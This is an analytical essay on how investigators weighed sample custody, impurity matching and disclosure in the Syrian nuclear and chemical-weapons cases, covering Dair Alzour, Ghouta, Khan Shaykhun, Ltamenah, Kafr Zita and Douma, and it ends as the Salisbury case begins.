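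On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the 2011 finding by consensus, on a proposal from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. It asked Grossi to keep reporting on the work still under way. The uranium remains in Syria, under IAEA monitoring.

### How far the discovery settles the origin of the particles

The fuel gives little reason to doubt the IAEA's main conclusion of 2011. Clad rods of natural uranium metal are made for reactors, whereas the exposed cooling pipes could in principle have served something else. Syria's only declared reactor, in Damascus, has a thermal power of 30 kilowatts, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026), and could not have needed 55 tonnes of fuel. That quantity also fits the alleged design. The IAEA estimated in 2011 that the reactor had 843 fuel channels, so 55 tonnes would put about 65 kilograms of uranium in each. The core of the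 Yongbyon reactor holds roughly 50 tonnes. It is also implausible that anyone planted 73 tonnes of uranium behind walls to frame Assad.

The discovery also confirms the IAEA's more limited inference from the particles, that Syria might have undeclared natural uranium. It doesn't settle whether the particles came from that uranium, because the building could have been a reactor and the missiles could still have contained uranium. But Syria is now known to have had a large supply of natural uranium metal, made into fuel for that building. Dust from the fuel, or from people and equipment that had been near it, is a much simpler explanation than an unusual munition that nobody has ever produced. This is still an inference, and press accounts of the 2026 report describe no comparison between the fuel and the 2008 particles.

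The *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States on Implementation of the NPT* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) said that the report confirmed the earlier findings of the IAEA and its Board. That is true of the reactor and of Syria's failure to declare it. The claim is too strong if it also covers the missiles, because the IAEA had only ever said there was a low probability that they were the source of the uranium.

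Britain told the Board that it was waiting to hear where the uranium had come from (Farrey (2026), *Syria*). Grossi said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", though the reactor was of a type that produces weapons material efficiently. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (Zappei (2026), *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

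The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) objects that the Board had acted on "non-conclusive assessments" and that Israel's attack had obstructed the investigation. Both points are partly fair. The 2011 finding was a judgement of probability that drew on images from governments with an interest in the outcome, and the bombing destroyed the best evidence before any inspector saw it. But Syria buried what was left and hid the fuel. Confirmation came in September 2026, just over eighteen years after the samples of June 2008, and only after Assad's government had fallen. If the Board had insisted on proof before acting, Syria could have avoided any finding for as long as Assad held power.

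The IAEA could still test the missile explanation directly. All natural uranium has nearly the same share of uranium-235, so a match on that alone would be weak evidence of a common source, but the impurities in the rods and scrap may be distinctive. If the agency kept some of the 2008 samples, laboratories could look for the same impurities in any particles large enough to measure. The excavation may also uncover pieces of the Israeli munitions in the buried rubble, which the IAEA has wanted to examine since 2009. Finding no uranium in them would count heavily against Syria's explanation.

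## Sarin samples from Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun

Laboratories found sarin in samples from the two deadliest sarin attacks of Syria's civil war, at Ghouta in August 2013 and Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. As with Dair Alzour, the arguments were mostly about who was responsible for what the laboratories had found. UN inspectors collected samples at Ghouta themselves within days, but inspectors never reached the site at Khan Shaykhun and had to rely partly on samples taken by others.

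### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets hit several opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the US government's estimate. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, and made up mostly of OPCW inspectors, was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations of chemical weapons use. The team entered the western suburb of Moadamiyah on 26 August, and Zamalka and Ein Tarma in the east on 28 and 29 August, during short ceasefires.

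The team took 30 environmental samples, including soil and material from rocket fragments, and blood from 34 survivors who had symptoms. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others the blood. The UN did not name them, but press reports placed them in Finland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. The laboratories found sarin in soil and on rocket fragments from the eastern suburbs. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that 85% of the blood samples had tested positive.

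The laboratories found no intact sarin in the environmental samples from Moadamiyah, although survivors from the suburb tested positive. Both results can be correct, because sarin evaporates and breaks down quickly on open ground in August, while the traces it leaves on blood proteins last for weeks.

The team's custody began at the site, but residents had been walking over the ground for days. The team noted in its September report that people had moved fragments and might have tampered with them. Even so, Russia did not dispute that poison gas had been used. President Vladimir Putin wrote in the New York Times that nobody doubted it, but that there was every reason to blame opposition forces trying to provoke foreign intervention. The UN team had no mandate to say who was responsible, and a custody record could not have shown whether Putin was right.

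### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria, was also under opposition control when people there began to collapse on the morning of 4 April 2017. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated the incident. Its role was to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons in Syria, but not to assign blame. It estimated that about 100 people died and at least 200 others survived acute exposure (OPCW, 2017).

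The mission's first two members left the Netherlands within a day. On the way they learned that three victims had died after evacuation to a neighbouring country, and they changed their route to attend the autopsies. The OPCW's Director-General later decided against a visit to the town, on the ground that the danger far outweighed any further confirmation. The team therefore could not choose where to take soil or look for parts of the weapon. It ended up with samples from six sources:

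| Samples | Taken by | Team present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and tissue from three bodies | Forensic staff | Yes | Exposure in all three |
| Blood from ten hospital patients and one interviewee | Medical staff | Yes | Exposure in eight |
| Blood from seven patients | Idlib Health Directorate | No | Exposure in all seven |
| Blood and other specimens from seven patients | Syrian American Medical Society | No | Exposure in four, three inconclusive |
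| Soil, rock, plants, clothes, dead animals | White Helmets | No | Sarin in soil from the crater |
| Soil, metal, bone, leaves | Unnamed volunteer, for the Syrian government | No | Sarin in soil from the crater |

The Idlib Health Directorate ran medical services in the opposition-held area, and the White Helmets, officially Syria Civil Defence, were rescue workers there.

For the blood, the OPCW reports exposure to "sarin or a sarin-like substance" because the usual test cannot distinguish between them. Sarin loses its fluorine atom when it binds to an enzyme in the blood. The analyst adds fluoride, which pulls the bound fragment off the enzyme and turns it back into sarin. A similar compound with a different atom in place of the fluorine would leave the same fragment and give the same result. The laboratories found sarin itself in the soil, so the soil results did not have this ambiguity.

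One of the ten hospital patients appeared to have ordinary injuries, and the laboratories found no nerve agent in his blood or urine. His negative result served as an accidental control, making it less likely that the laboratories were contaminating every sample they received.

The mission graded its evidence by custody. Primary evidence was first-hand testimony and specimens taken in front of the team and kept in its possession. Samples from others counted as secondary if testimony, documents or images supported them sufficiently, and as tertiary if not. This order is sensible, but secondary samples are only as reliable as their support is independent of the person who supplied them. The White Helmet who had taken the soil also explained each sample at the handover and supplied photographs in a later interview. Other witnesses backed up his account, but the OPCW conceded that it could not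 fully verify custody before the handover.

The team had a better check for two of the blood samples, because the names on them matched people whose blood the team had seen taken or could still see taken. One of these people, an interviewee, agreed to give fresh blood on 1 May. DNA tests showed that each pair of samples came from the same person, and all four samples were positive. The medical groups could not easily have known which samples the team would be able to check, so the matches give good support to the groups' other samples. They do not prove that each one was genuine, because if half of the groups' samples had been false, both checks would still have come out right one time in four.

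### Why it mattered that both sides found sarin

The Syrian government's samples came from a volunteer it did not name. Its Scientific Studies and Research Centre analysed them first and reported that two soil samples from the crater in the road contained sarin, an impurity from sarin production, and hexamine, a chemical that Syria had used in its own sarin. The OPCW's laboratory confirmed the sarin in portions it received in June. Two designated laboratories had already found sarin in crater soil from the White Helmets.

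If the White Helmets had added sarin to their jars, the government's jars should have contained none. Collusion is hardly credible, since each blamed the other's side for the attack. The matching results largely settled whether the samples had been tampered with after collection, which no seal could have done because the OPCW had not taken the samples itself. They also made it very difficult for Syria to deny that there was sarin in the crater. The government had no reason to fabricate the hexamine finding, which later counted against it.

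The agreement doesn't rule out staging, because both sides would have collected any sarin planted in the crater. The blood samples and autopsies rule out a staging in which nobody was poisoned, but not one in which the people responsible were willing to kill.

Syria put forward two witnesses who gave another account. One said an armed group had stored weapons and barrels in a house in the town. The other said an explosion woke him at about seven and he saw a cloud over a "chemical warehouse". Both said no aircraft appeared until around eleven. Syria's own laboratory had tested soil from a place listed only as "the house" and found nothing. If that was the alleged store, the result counts against the witnesses' account, though a sample taken from the wrong spot could have missed the chemical.

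### Matching the impurities

To link the sarin to a producer, chemists examined the other chemicals found with it. Syria made binary sarin by mixing two less dangerous liquids shortly before use. One was methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and the other was mainly isopropanol, a common alcohol. Mixing 100 kilograms of DF with 60 kilograms of isopropanol can produce at most 140 kilograms of sarin, along with 20 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride, an acid that corrodes the bomb and breaks down the sarin. Syria added hexamine to the isopropanol to bind this acid.

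Hexamine alone is weak evidence because manufacturers also use it in camping fuel and explosives. But the method used to make DF leaves other traces. In the crater soil from Khan Shaykhun, one designated laboratory found hexafluorophosphate and several phosphorus compounds that can come from leftover ingredients. A combination of such impurities is much harder to explain by chance than any one of them.

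Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and given up its declared stockpile, so investigators had Syrian DF for comparison. In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN-OPCW body set up to assign responsibility, concluded that the Khan Shaykhun sarin had most likely been made with DF from that stockpile, and held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. Reuters reported in January 2018 that laboratories had found a similar match for the UN's samples from Ghouta.

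The inference assumes that the reference samples represent what Syria produced, that weathering has not distorted the pattern, and that other producers would have left a different one. If one in 50 batches from other producers showed the same pattern, a match would favour Syrian manufacture over another producer by 50 to 1. But sarin that rebels made from stolen Syrian DF would match just as well as the army's. To tell the two apart, investigators need evidence about who had the chemical and who delivered it.

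### Ltamenah and Russia's objections

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism in November 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted, over Russian and Syrian opposition, to give the organisation the power to identify perpetrators itself. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team covered three attacks on Ltamenah, 15 kilometres south of Khan Shaykhun, in its first report (OPCW, 2020). It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March 2017 and a chlorine cylinder on 25 March.

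Custody was much weaker there than at Khan Shaykhun. According to the OPCW (2017) report on the 30 March attack, the White Helmets collected the first soil and gravel the next day and handed them over on 12 April. They did not collect the munition parts until July. Metal from the 24 March crater reached the OPCW only on 19 February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack.

The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020), submitted that June, attacks the findings on almost every ground. Several of its objections concern whether sarin was present at all:

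- Nobody could be sure that the samples came from Ltamenah, or even from Syria. The investigators never visited, Syria took no part, and as far as Russia knew the OPCW had given Syria no portion of the samples.
- Sarin decomposes within hours in warm weather, yet laboratories found it months later.
- Nobody died in the two sarin attacks, medical records were missing, and blood and hair from two alleged victims were negative.
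- The two laboratories reported different chemicals in the same samples, and accounts of the 24 March crater gave different sizes.

Russia's other objections mainly concern responsibility. Russia argued that Syria was already winning in the area and had no need of sarin, while Syria's opponents stood to gain from a foreign reaction. It said the metal was too corroded to be recent and might come from old bombs that Syria had converted to conventional explosives. It called the Syrian recipe an open secret that others could copy. It also objected to anonymous witnesses, flight data from opposition spotters, and sources funded by states hostile to Syria, and cited a video of a man walking through the supposedly contaminated area in flip-flops.

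The OPCW had already answered part of this in its two reports. For the main fragment from 24 March, investigators reconstructed the missing months from videos whose locations a specialist institute had checked, interviews with the people who collected it, and OPCW records. They did the same for a soil sample taken from the crater two days after the attack. Two designated laboratories found sarin in both. The investigators set aside another fragment because its origin was uncertain and they could not fully confirm its custody.

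This serious attempt at repair also exposed an error. The White Helmets had handed over one piece of a bomb's nose with the samples from 30 March, and the 2017 report listed it under that attack. The OPCW investigators later used videos and forensic comparison to trace it to the crater of 24 March. Both laboratories had found sarin on the piece, so the mistake did not affect the chemical findings, but it would have mattered in a trial about one of the attacks.

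The negative blood tests prove little, because the team took the blood and hair almost four months after the attack and had written that a positive result was very unlikely by then. The absence of deaths is harder to explain, as Russia pointed out, because the bomb could carry over 100 kilograms of sarin. But there were few victims, and the attacks hit farmland outside the town. The reported sizes of one crater could differ because witnesses estimated it by eye and investigators measured it from video.

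Russia's point about decay deserves more attention because both laboratories found intact sarin only in six metal items, which had lain in the open until July. Both found an impurity from sarin production in all five samples collected the day after the 30 March attack, but only one found intact sarin in those samples. Buried metal, paint or a crevice could protect a residue, and the OPCW's advisers estimate that agents in stored samples can survive for years in the best case. Someone could also have added sarin to the metal before the handover, but this is less plausible because the early samples already contained the impurity. Measurements of how much sarin and how much of each breakdown product remained would be better evidence, but the published tables show only which chemicals were present.

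The Russian paper is less convincing on corrosion. It says that the duration of the corrosion is difficult to judge from photographs, but also that it clearly exceeds five years. It does not account for the acid that binary sarin releases, which could speed up rusting. But the Russian Federation was right that part of an M4000, a Syrian bomb designed for chemicals, does not by itself prove a chemical attack. Syria said it had converted 2,000 such bombs and used them up before it joined the Convention, and the OPCW could not verify this.

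The OPCW investigators considered throughout whether the attacks had been staged. They asked Syria for evidence in December 2019 and received none. They based their finding of responsibility mainly on evidence other than the samples, including flight data for a Syrian Su-22 that left Shayrat airbase shortly before the 24 March attack. They said that the sarin's impurity profile "strongly correlates" with the one expected from Syria's process. The details are in a classified annex that every member state, including Russia, can read. Outsiders can't judge how hard the profile would be to copy, so they can't fully settle the objection about the recipe. Besides the recipe, a forger would need similar raw materials, skilled chemists and probably a bomb.

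Russia had a fair complaint about Shayrat. The United States bombed the base on 7 April 2017 and later joined its allies in voting down a Russian and Iranian proposal to inspect it. An inspection that found nothing would have been weak evidence, since sealed bombs leave little behind, but the refusal gave Russia an argument it could use for years.

### The weapons found in 2026

Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors access to places he had never declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team sent in early May found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. The team also found thousands of pages of documents, as well as chemicals and equipment that were still under analysis. Samples from barrels buried elsewhere had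 earlier tested positive for two chemical warfare agents. The OPCW has information on more than 100 suspected places beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and by late May it had visited just over 20.

The finds show that Syria's declaration was seriously incomplete. They also undermine the argument that Syria could not have carried out the 2017 attacks because it had given up its chemical weapons. Former rebels now govern Syria and may have a motive to plant evidence against Assad. Faking dozens of munitions at several sites, with matching documents, would take a lot of work, but the OPCW still needs to establish who controlled each site after December 2024. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also vanished from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

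The finds do not yet show who fired the rockets at Ghouta. The OPCW's first account does not give the rockets' type or contents. The UN team had measured an unusual rocket, about 330 millimetres in diameter, at Zamalka and Ein Tarma, and some of Syria's defenders suggested that rebels had built it. That suggestion becomes much less credible if the new rockets are of the same type and came from an army store. They still would not show who gave the order or whether anyone had captured similar rockets. Any M4000 bombs among the finds would likewise cast doubt on Syria's claim to have used up or converted its stock, but would not prove that one of them fell on Ltamenah.

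Investigators could learn more by comparing any recovered DF with the impurities in the samples from Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, and by checking the documents for serial numbers and deliveries. They need to do this before the weapons are destroyed. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council approved faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, and the OPCW is working out with Syria how to preserve the evidence.

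### Late evidence from Kafr Zita

The OPCW (2026) report on Kafr Zita, a chlorine case published in January, shows how investigators now treat objects that reach them late. It concludes that there are reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder there on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder on 12 April 2017, more than six months later, and the OPCW has kept it ever since.

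To cover the missing months, investigators relied on photographs from the morning after the attack. A munitions specialist compared the cylinder in storage with the one in the photographs and judged them to be the same. The photographs already showed corrosion around the top, so nobody could have produced all of it shortly before the handover. Stamps in the metal showed that the cylinder had been made for chlorine in 2001.

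In October 2024, eight years after the attack, the team took 12 new samples from the cylinder. It tested them for chloride, which chlorine leaves behind when it reacts and which, unlike sarin, does not decay. Rust from inside the cylinder contained 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram. Samples from the outside contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram at the neck but only 0.2 and 0.3 on the body, as expected if gas had streamed out of the top. The ring at the base contained 0.6, so the level did not fall steadily with distance from the neck. Bleach also leaves chloride, so the team tested the paint as well. Chlorine gas dissolves into dried paint and can alter it in ways that bleach is less able to.

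These results are good evidence that the cylinder released chlorine. They can't show how it got there, since someone could have opened it on the ground. To determine that, the team used the dents, the remains of fins photographed near the impact point, witness accounts, and records of military operations. The new Syrian government supplied original documents and offered full access to the country, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of these investigations. But security problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zita.

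## The dispute over what the Douma samples showed

At Douma, on the edge of Damascus, OPCW inspectors did reach the scene of an alleged chlorine attack, and they took most of their samples in front of Syrian officials. People argued about what the samples showed, but hardly anyone disputed where they came from. The argument grew worse when two of the OPCW's own inspectors challenged its conclusions.

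### From the attack to the first sample

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during heavy shelling of rebel-held Douma, residents reported that gas had killed people in their homes. Witnesses later said 43 people had died. Opposition groups blamed the government, which accused the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam of fabricating the attack. On 10 April Syria asked the OPCW to send its Fact-Finding Mission, and the team reached Damascus on 14 April. The same day, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria over the attack, before any inspector had visited Douma.

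The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) explains the further delay. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines and sleeper cells, and the UN's security staff agreed. On 17 or 18 April (the report gives both dates), a team scouting the site came under fire. The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

Two buildings mattered most. Videos showed most of the dead in and around an apartment block that the OPCW calls Location 2. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof terrace, with the nozzle over a hole in the concrete. At the other building, Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a top-floor flat with a hole in the roof. Two people reportedly fell ill after visiting that flat, but witnesses described no deaths there.

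Nobody had secured Location 2 in the meantime, and many people could have touched the cylinder. Syrian officials said they had no authority to open some locked flats in the building. On 1 May they refused to let the team seal the cylinders, and it could not do so until 3 June, eight weeks after the attack. The team never examined the dead. Syria set conditions for exhuming them, and the OPCW dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

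The team took 81 samples in Douma with its own equipment, then sealed and filmed them in front of Syrian officials. On 23 April it gave Syria photographs of the seals from Location 2. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands later opened and divided the samples with a Syrian representative present. Russia complained that Syria received its portions six months late and only after pressure, although the OPCW's timeline dates the delivery to 24 May, about three weeks after the team left Damascus. In its written replies to Syria and Russia, the OPCW (2019) did not address the date but said its agreement with Syria set no time or place for dividing samples. That may be correct, but because the laboratory divided the samples after the journey, only the seals could reveal a swap along the way.

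The other 48 samples came from a neighbouring country. A second team there watched medical staff draw blood from some witnesses and accepted blood, clothing and timber from others. Syria asked how credible such samples were without a chain of custody. The OPCW answered that when it weighed each sample, it considered how far removed the person who handed it over was from its collection. The objection matters little for the chlorine finding, which rests mainly on samples from Douma.

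### No nerve agent, but traces of chlorine chemistry

Two designated laboratories analysed 44 of the 129 samples, reporting on 31 in May 2018 and the other 13 in February 2019. They found no nerve agents or their breakdown products in the environmental samples or in blood plasma from 11 people. This is good evidence against sarin, which leaves traces on blood proteins for weeks, although all 11 people were survivors.

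The laboratories did find chlorinated organic compounds, which are carbon-based molecules with chlorine attached. Chlorine gas itself is almost impossible to detect after two weeks. Sunlight breaks it down, and it reacts quickly with moisture to form hydrochloric acid and hypochlorous acid. In the body, most of the known markers of exposure return to normal within one to three days. The OPCW therefore looked for more stable compounds that chlorine forms with wood, cloth and concrete, but each of them can have another source:

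| Compound | Where the laboratories found it | How chlorine gas could form it | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornyl chloride | Two wood samples | Its acid reacts with pinene, a compound in softwood | Other gases that release the same acid; burning PVC |
| Trichlorophenol | Wood, concrete, cloth | Hypochlorous acid reacts with phenol | Bleach; wood preservative |
| Chloroacetic acids, chloral hydrate | Concrete, wood, cloth | Active chlorine reacts with organic matter | Bleach; chlorinated tap water |
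| Chloride | Cylinders, bedding, walls | It is what remains when chlorine has reacted | Salt; old residue in a chlorine cylinder |

Bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol are more informative together than either is alone. Hydrochloric acid can produce bornyl chloride but doesn't turn phenol into trichlorophenol, so the OPCW concluded that neither phosgene nor cyanogen chloride, two other toxic gases, could have been the only chemical present. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol, but it is alkaline and so an unlikely source of hydrochloric acid. Chlorine gas explains both compounds, but two innocent sources together could also do so, such as preserved timber in a basement where people burned plastic. Witnesses said burning plastic was common in Douma.

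The best sample was a damp slat of wood from under the cylinder at Location 4. Both laboratories found bornyl chloride in it, and one also found trichlorophenol. Syria called it contradictory that the slat was so contaminated when inspectors had detected no leak. The OPCW replied that the cylinder had leaked before the inspectors arrived, which answers the objection.

The OPCW ruled out bleach mainly because its team saw no discoloration at Location 2 or Location 4. The team also saw corroded metal throughout the flat at Location 4, but could not tell whether the corrosion at Location 2 was natural. The OPCW then argued that hypochlorous acid forms when chlorine meets water, so the gas must have been there first. This argument is weak because diluted bleach also contains hypochlorous acid.

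Russia objected that the two laboratories reported the same chlorinated compound in only one of 33 environmental samples, the slat. The OPCW answered that it considered each laboratory's findings "factual", which is hard to reconcile with its usual rule that both laboratories must report a chemical. The mismatch may have a harmless explanation, because one laboratory may not have looked for unscheduled chemicals. Its entries often record little more than the absence of scheduled ones. The OPCW did not say whether this explained the mismatch.

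The chemical evidence is therefore strongest at Location 4, where nobody is reported to have died, and weaker at Location 2, where most of the bodies were.

### Missing levels and background samples

In October 2019 Brendan Whelan, a former member of the mission, presented his evidence to a panel in Brussels. The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers and has close links to WikiLeaks, had organised the meeting. The panel was hardly neutral, but its main complaint about the chemistry is a good one. It said investigators had figures for specific samples and withheld them. The OPCW based its first conclusion on the "levels" of chlorinated organic compounds but never published those levels. It had at least some measurements, because it reported that the slat had the highest content of any wood sample.

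The OPCW published a few chloride figures. A wipe from the thread of the cylinder at Location 2 contained 13,000 parts per million, and one from a kitchen wall a floor below contained 1,100. This difference shows little, because a cylinder that once held chlorine could have chloride on its thread no matter where someone emptied it.

The panel also complained that the OPCW reported no results for its control samples. The mission knew it needed controls, because chloride and many chlorinated compounds are normally present in the environment. The OPCW's interim report (2018) lists a control sample of debris from 20 metres west of the entrance to Location 2, as well as blank swabs and wipes, but none of them appears in the published results for that building.

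Suppose, with invented figures, that debris beside the cylinder contained 200 parts per million of trichloroacetic acid. A level of 2 in the control debris would show that something at the cylinder had released reactive chlorine. A level of 200 could mean that the compound was common in Douma, or that the gas had spread, since witnesses reported smelling a chemical well beyond 20 metres. Concrete and treated timber from a bombed house in another district would have made a better comparison. Even an ideal background sample would not show whether the source was gas or bleach, or how a cylinder had arrived.

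The comparison matters for trichlorophenol, which the OPCW treated as evidence of chlorine when it was found in wood from the two buildings. Dust from the tunnel to Douma's hospital also contained trichlorophenol, yet the OPCW reported finding no chemicals there that were relevant to the allegation. The dust is not a clean background sample either, because some witnesses saw a yellow-green cloud near the tunnel's entrance. The OPCW should have explained why the compound counted as evidence in one place and not in the other.

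### What the toxicologists thought

In June 2018 the OPCW consulted German military toxicologists, who judged that the victims' symptoms and apparently sudden collapse did not fit chlorine. The journalist Aaron Maté, who supports Whelan, reports that they also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report mentions consultations with toxicologists in September and October but omits the June meeting. It acknowledges that the OPCW could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical, but does not mention that some experts thought the medical evidence counted against chlorine.

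In its later legal case against Whelan, the OPCW acknowledged that information from toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report", according to a passage that Maté quotes. He calls this an admission of censorship, but the passage does not give a reason for the omission. The OPCW had placed the information in its most secret category, and Maté says the organization has never explained why it left out the toxicologists' opinion.

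The toxicologists' opinion also has limits. The dated videos from inside Location 2 were recorded 13 to 16 hours after the reported attack, and in one of them people seem to have moved many of the bodies to a single room, so the position of the bodies is uncertain evidence of how quickly the victims collapsed. The heavy foam at their mouths is harder to dismiss. For its 2023 report, the OPCW consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations". Maté objects that this expert assessed witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam in the videos.

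Russia also asked how one cylinder on a ventilated upper floor could have killed so many people lower down. The OPCW replied that it had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the amount of gas, because it did not know enough about the air flow in the building. A rough calculation suggests that one cylinder could have held enough gas. The 60 to 70 kilograms that Russia gave as the cylinder's capacity would make about 22 cubic metres of gas. If a tenth of it stayed in rooms and stairwells holding 2,000 cubic metres of air, the average concentration would be about 1,100 parts per million. Safety references often list 1,000 parts per million as fatal within a few breaths. The volume of air and the share that stayed are guesses, and the calculation does not show that the gas reached the victims.

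### The engineering paper

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped the mission in Syria, wrote his own study of the two cylinders, dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report. He concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would mean the attack was staged. A group of academics sceptical of the official account published the study that May.

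According to al-bab (2019), a website run by the journalist Brian Whitaker, the OPCW said it had left the paper out because the paper pointed towards blame, which was outside the mission's mandate. It said it had passed the paper to the new team with the power to identify perpetrators. This reason is only partly convincing, because the mission's report used engineering studies to conclude that the cylinder at Location 2 had made the hole beneath it, which implies that the cylinder had fallen from somewhere. If the mandate covered how the hole was made, it also covered a study that reached a different conclusion.

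The OPCW's better argument is the quality of its own studies. It told Syria that experts from three countries had carried out three independent analyses using the team's photographs and measurements, and had reached compatible results by different methods. Russia blamed the holes on mortar or artillery shells and pointed to soot and fragment marks. The OPCW replied that the fragmentation typical of an explosion was missing, and that someone had reportedly lit a fire in the room afterwards. But Henderson recorded fragmentation marks in his paper. Photographs could help outsiders judge, as could the experts' full calculations, which the OPCW has not published.

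Russia also argued that helicopters over Douma would have flown at 2,000 metres or more, so the cylinders would have struck at about 200 metres per second and caused much more damage. That figure does not account for air resistance. A cylinder of the reported size that weighed 120 kilograms and fell on its side would reach a terminal speed of roughly 65 to 90 metres per second, though it would fall faster nose first. According to Russia's reading of the diagrams, the OPCW's simulations used 30 to 60 metres per second. This weakens the objection, but it is still a reason to publish the calculations.

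Russia disputed how the cylinders had arrived, not whether chlorine might have been on them. Chemical traces could not show how they had arrived, as was also true of the cylinder from Kafr Zita. Syria also pointed to a yellow cylinder in a warehouse that rebels had used. The OPCW said that this cylinder differed from the other two, but for safety reasons the team did not sample its contents.

In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, controlled by an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had flown from Dumayr airbase and carried out the attack. The undeclared munitions that inspectors found in 2026 don't show how these two cylinders reached the buildings.

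### The leak inquiry and the tribunal

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how outside investigators interviewed 29 people about the leak. They concluded that Henderson, "Inspector A", had given secret material to university professors and misled them into believing the OPCW had officially hired them. They also found that Whelan, "Inspector B", had discussed secret information with staff who did not need to know it. They did not have enough evidence to conclude that either man had sent the engineering paper to the website.

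The OPCW also used the inquiry to question the two men's knowledge. Henderson was not a member of the mission and had no access to much of its evidence. Whelan never went to Douma, because he had not completed the training, and he had agreed in writing to the interim report. He left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The timing of his departure is a fair objection on the engineering studies, which came later, but a weaker one on the chemistry, because 31 of the 44 sample results had arrived in May. A finding that someone broke secrecy rules also does not show that the person was wrong.

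In disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022, the OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working for it again. He challenged the decisions at the UN's International Labour Organization, whose tribunal hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to the commentator Kevork Almassian, the tribunal set the decisions aside and awarded Whelan €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process.

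The tribunal did not decide whether anyone used chlorine at Douma, who was responsible, or whether the OPCW had suppressed evidence. Commentators on opposite sides agree on this. Almassian, who considers Whelan vindicated, acknowledges that the tribunal did not rule on the Douma evidence. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), which is scathing about Whelan, also treats the case as one about disciplinary procedure. Whelan (2026) wrote that the ruling "isn't an absolute win". The ruling still weakens the OPCW's use of the inquiry against him, because the OPCW denied him a fair hearing and so can't easily cite the result as proof that he was unreliable.

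### What disclosure could have settled

Better custody would have changed little at Douma. Even if the inspectors had sealed the cylinders on the first day and given Syria its portions of the samples at the site, the same people would still have disagreed about bleach, background levels and the height of the fall. Outsiders needed the measurements and the reasoning behind the conclusions to settle those questions, but the OPCW kept much of both secret.

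Some of that secrecy was justified. Witnesses from a war zone could be killed if their names came out, and a hostile government may put pressure on a laboratory it can identify. But publishing the trichlorophenol levels in concrete would have endangered nobody. For each sample, the OPCW could have published the amount of each compound, the smallest amount the laboratory could detect and whether the laboratory had looked for it, along with the results for blanks and controls. If the levels were far above background, the OPCW could have used these figures to answer the critics' best argument in 2019. Otherwise, member states needed to know that before they accepted the conclusion.

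Deciding whether to publish dissent is more difficult. Russia would have quoted a minority opinion at every meeting, and an inspector with a weak case could use one to cast doubt on sound work. The OPCW could have limited the damage by printing the toxicologists' doubts and Henderson's argument in an annex, with its reasons for rejecting them. Instead, both reached the public through leaks, without those reasons, and people who could not judge the engineering took their omission as evidence of a cover-up. The OPCW then spent years defending its treatment of two inspectors as well as its findings.

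The OPCW could still publish the laboratories' original measurements with the names removed. If it has kept the control debris from Location 2, a laboratory could test it, although some compounds may have decayed after more than eight years in storage. Syria's new government could also look for the sample portions its predecessor received in 2018.

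## Salisbury and Ukraine, where the accusing state invited the inspectors

In Salisbury in 2018 and in Ukraine since 2024, the accusing state hosted the inspectors, whereas in Syria the accused government did. Britain and Ukraine each said that Russia had used chemicals on their territory and asked the OPCW to check the evidence.

The United Kingdom and Ukraine both requested a Technical Assistance Visit from the OPCW. Paragraph 38(e) of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's staff to give members technical help, including the evaluation of chemicals. The requesting state lets the team in, makes witnesses available and hands over any samples it has already collected. The report goes first to that state, which can ask the OPCW to publish it but could also keep an unwelcome result from the public.

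Legally, the visit is a service to the member that asked for it, not an inspection of another state, so the accused state has no right to send an observer, keep a portion of the soil or countersign the list of samples. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but none ever has.

### What the team collected in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, in southern England. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. British scientists identified a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had first developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

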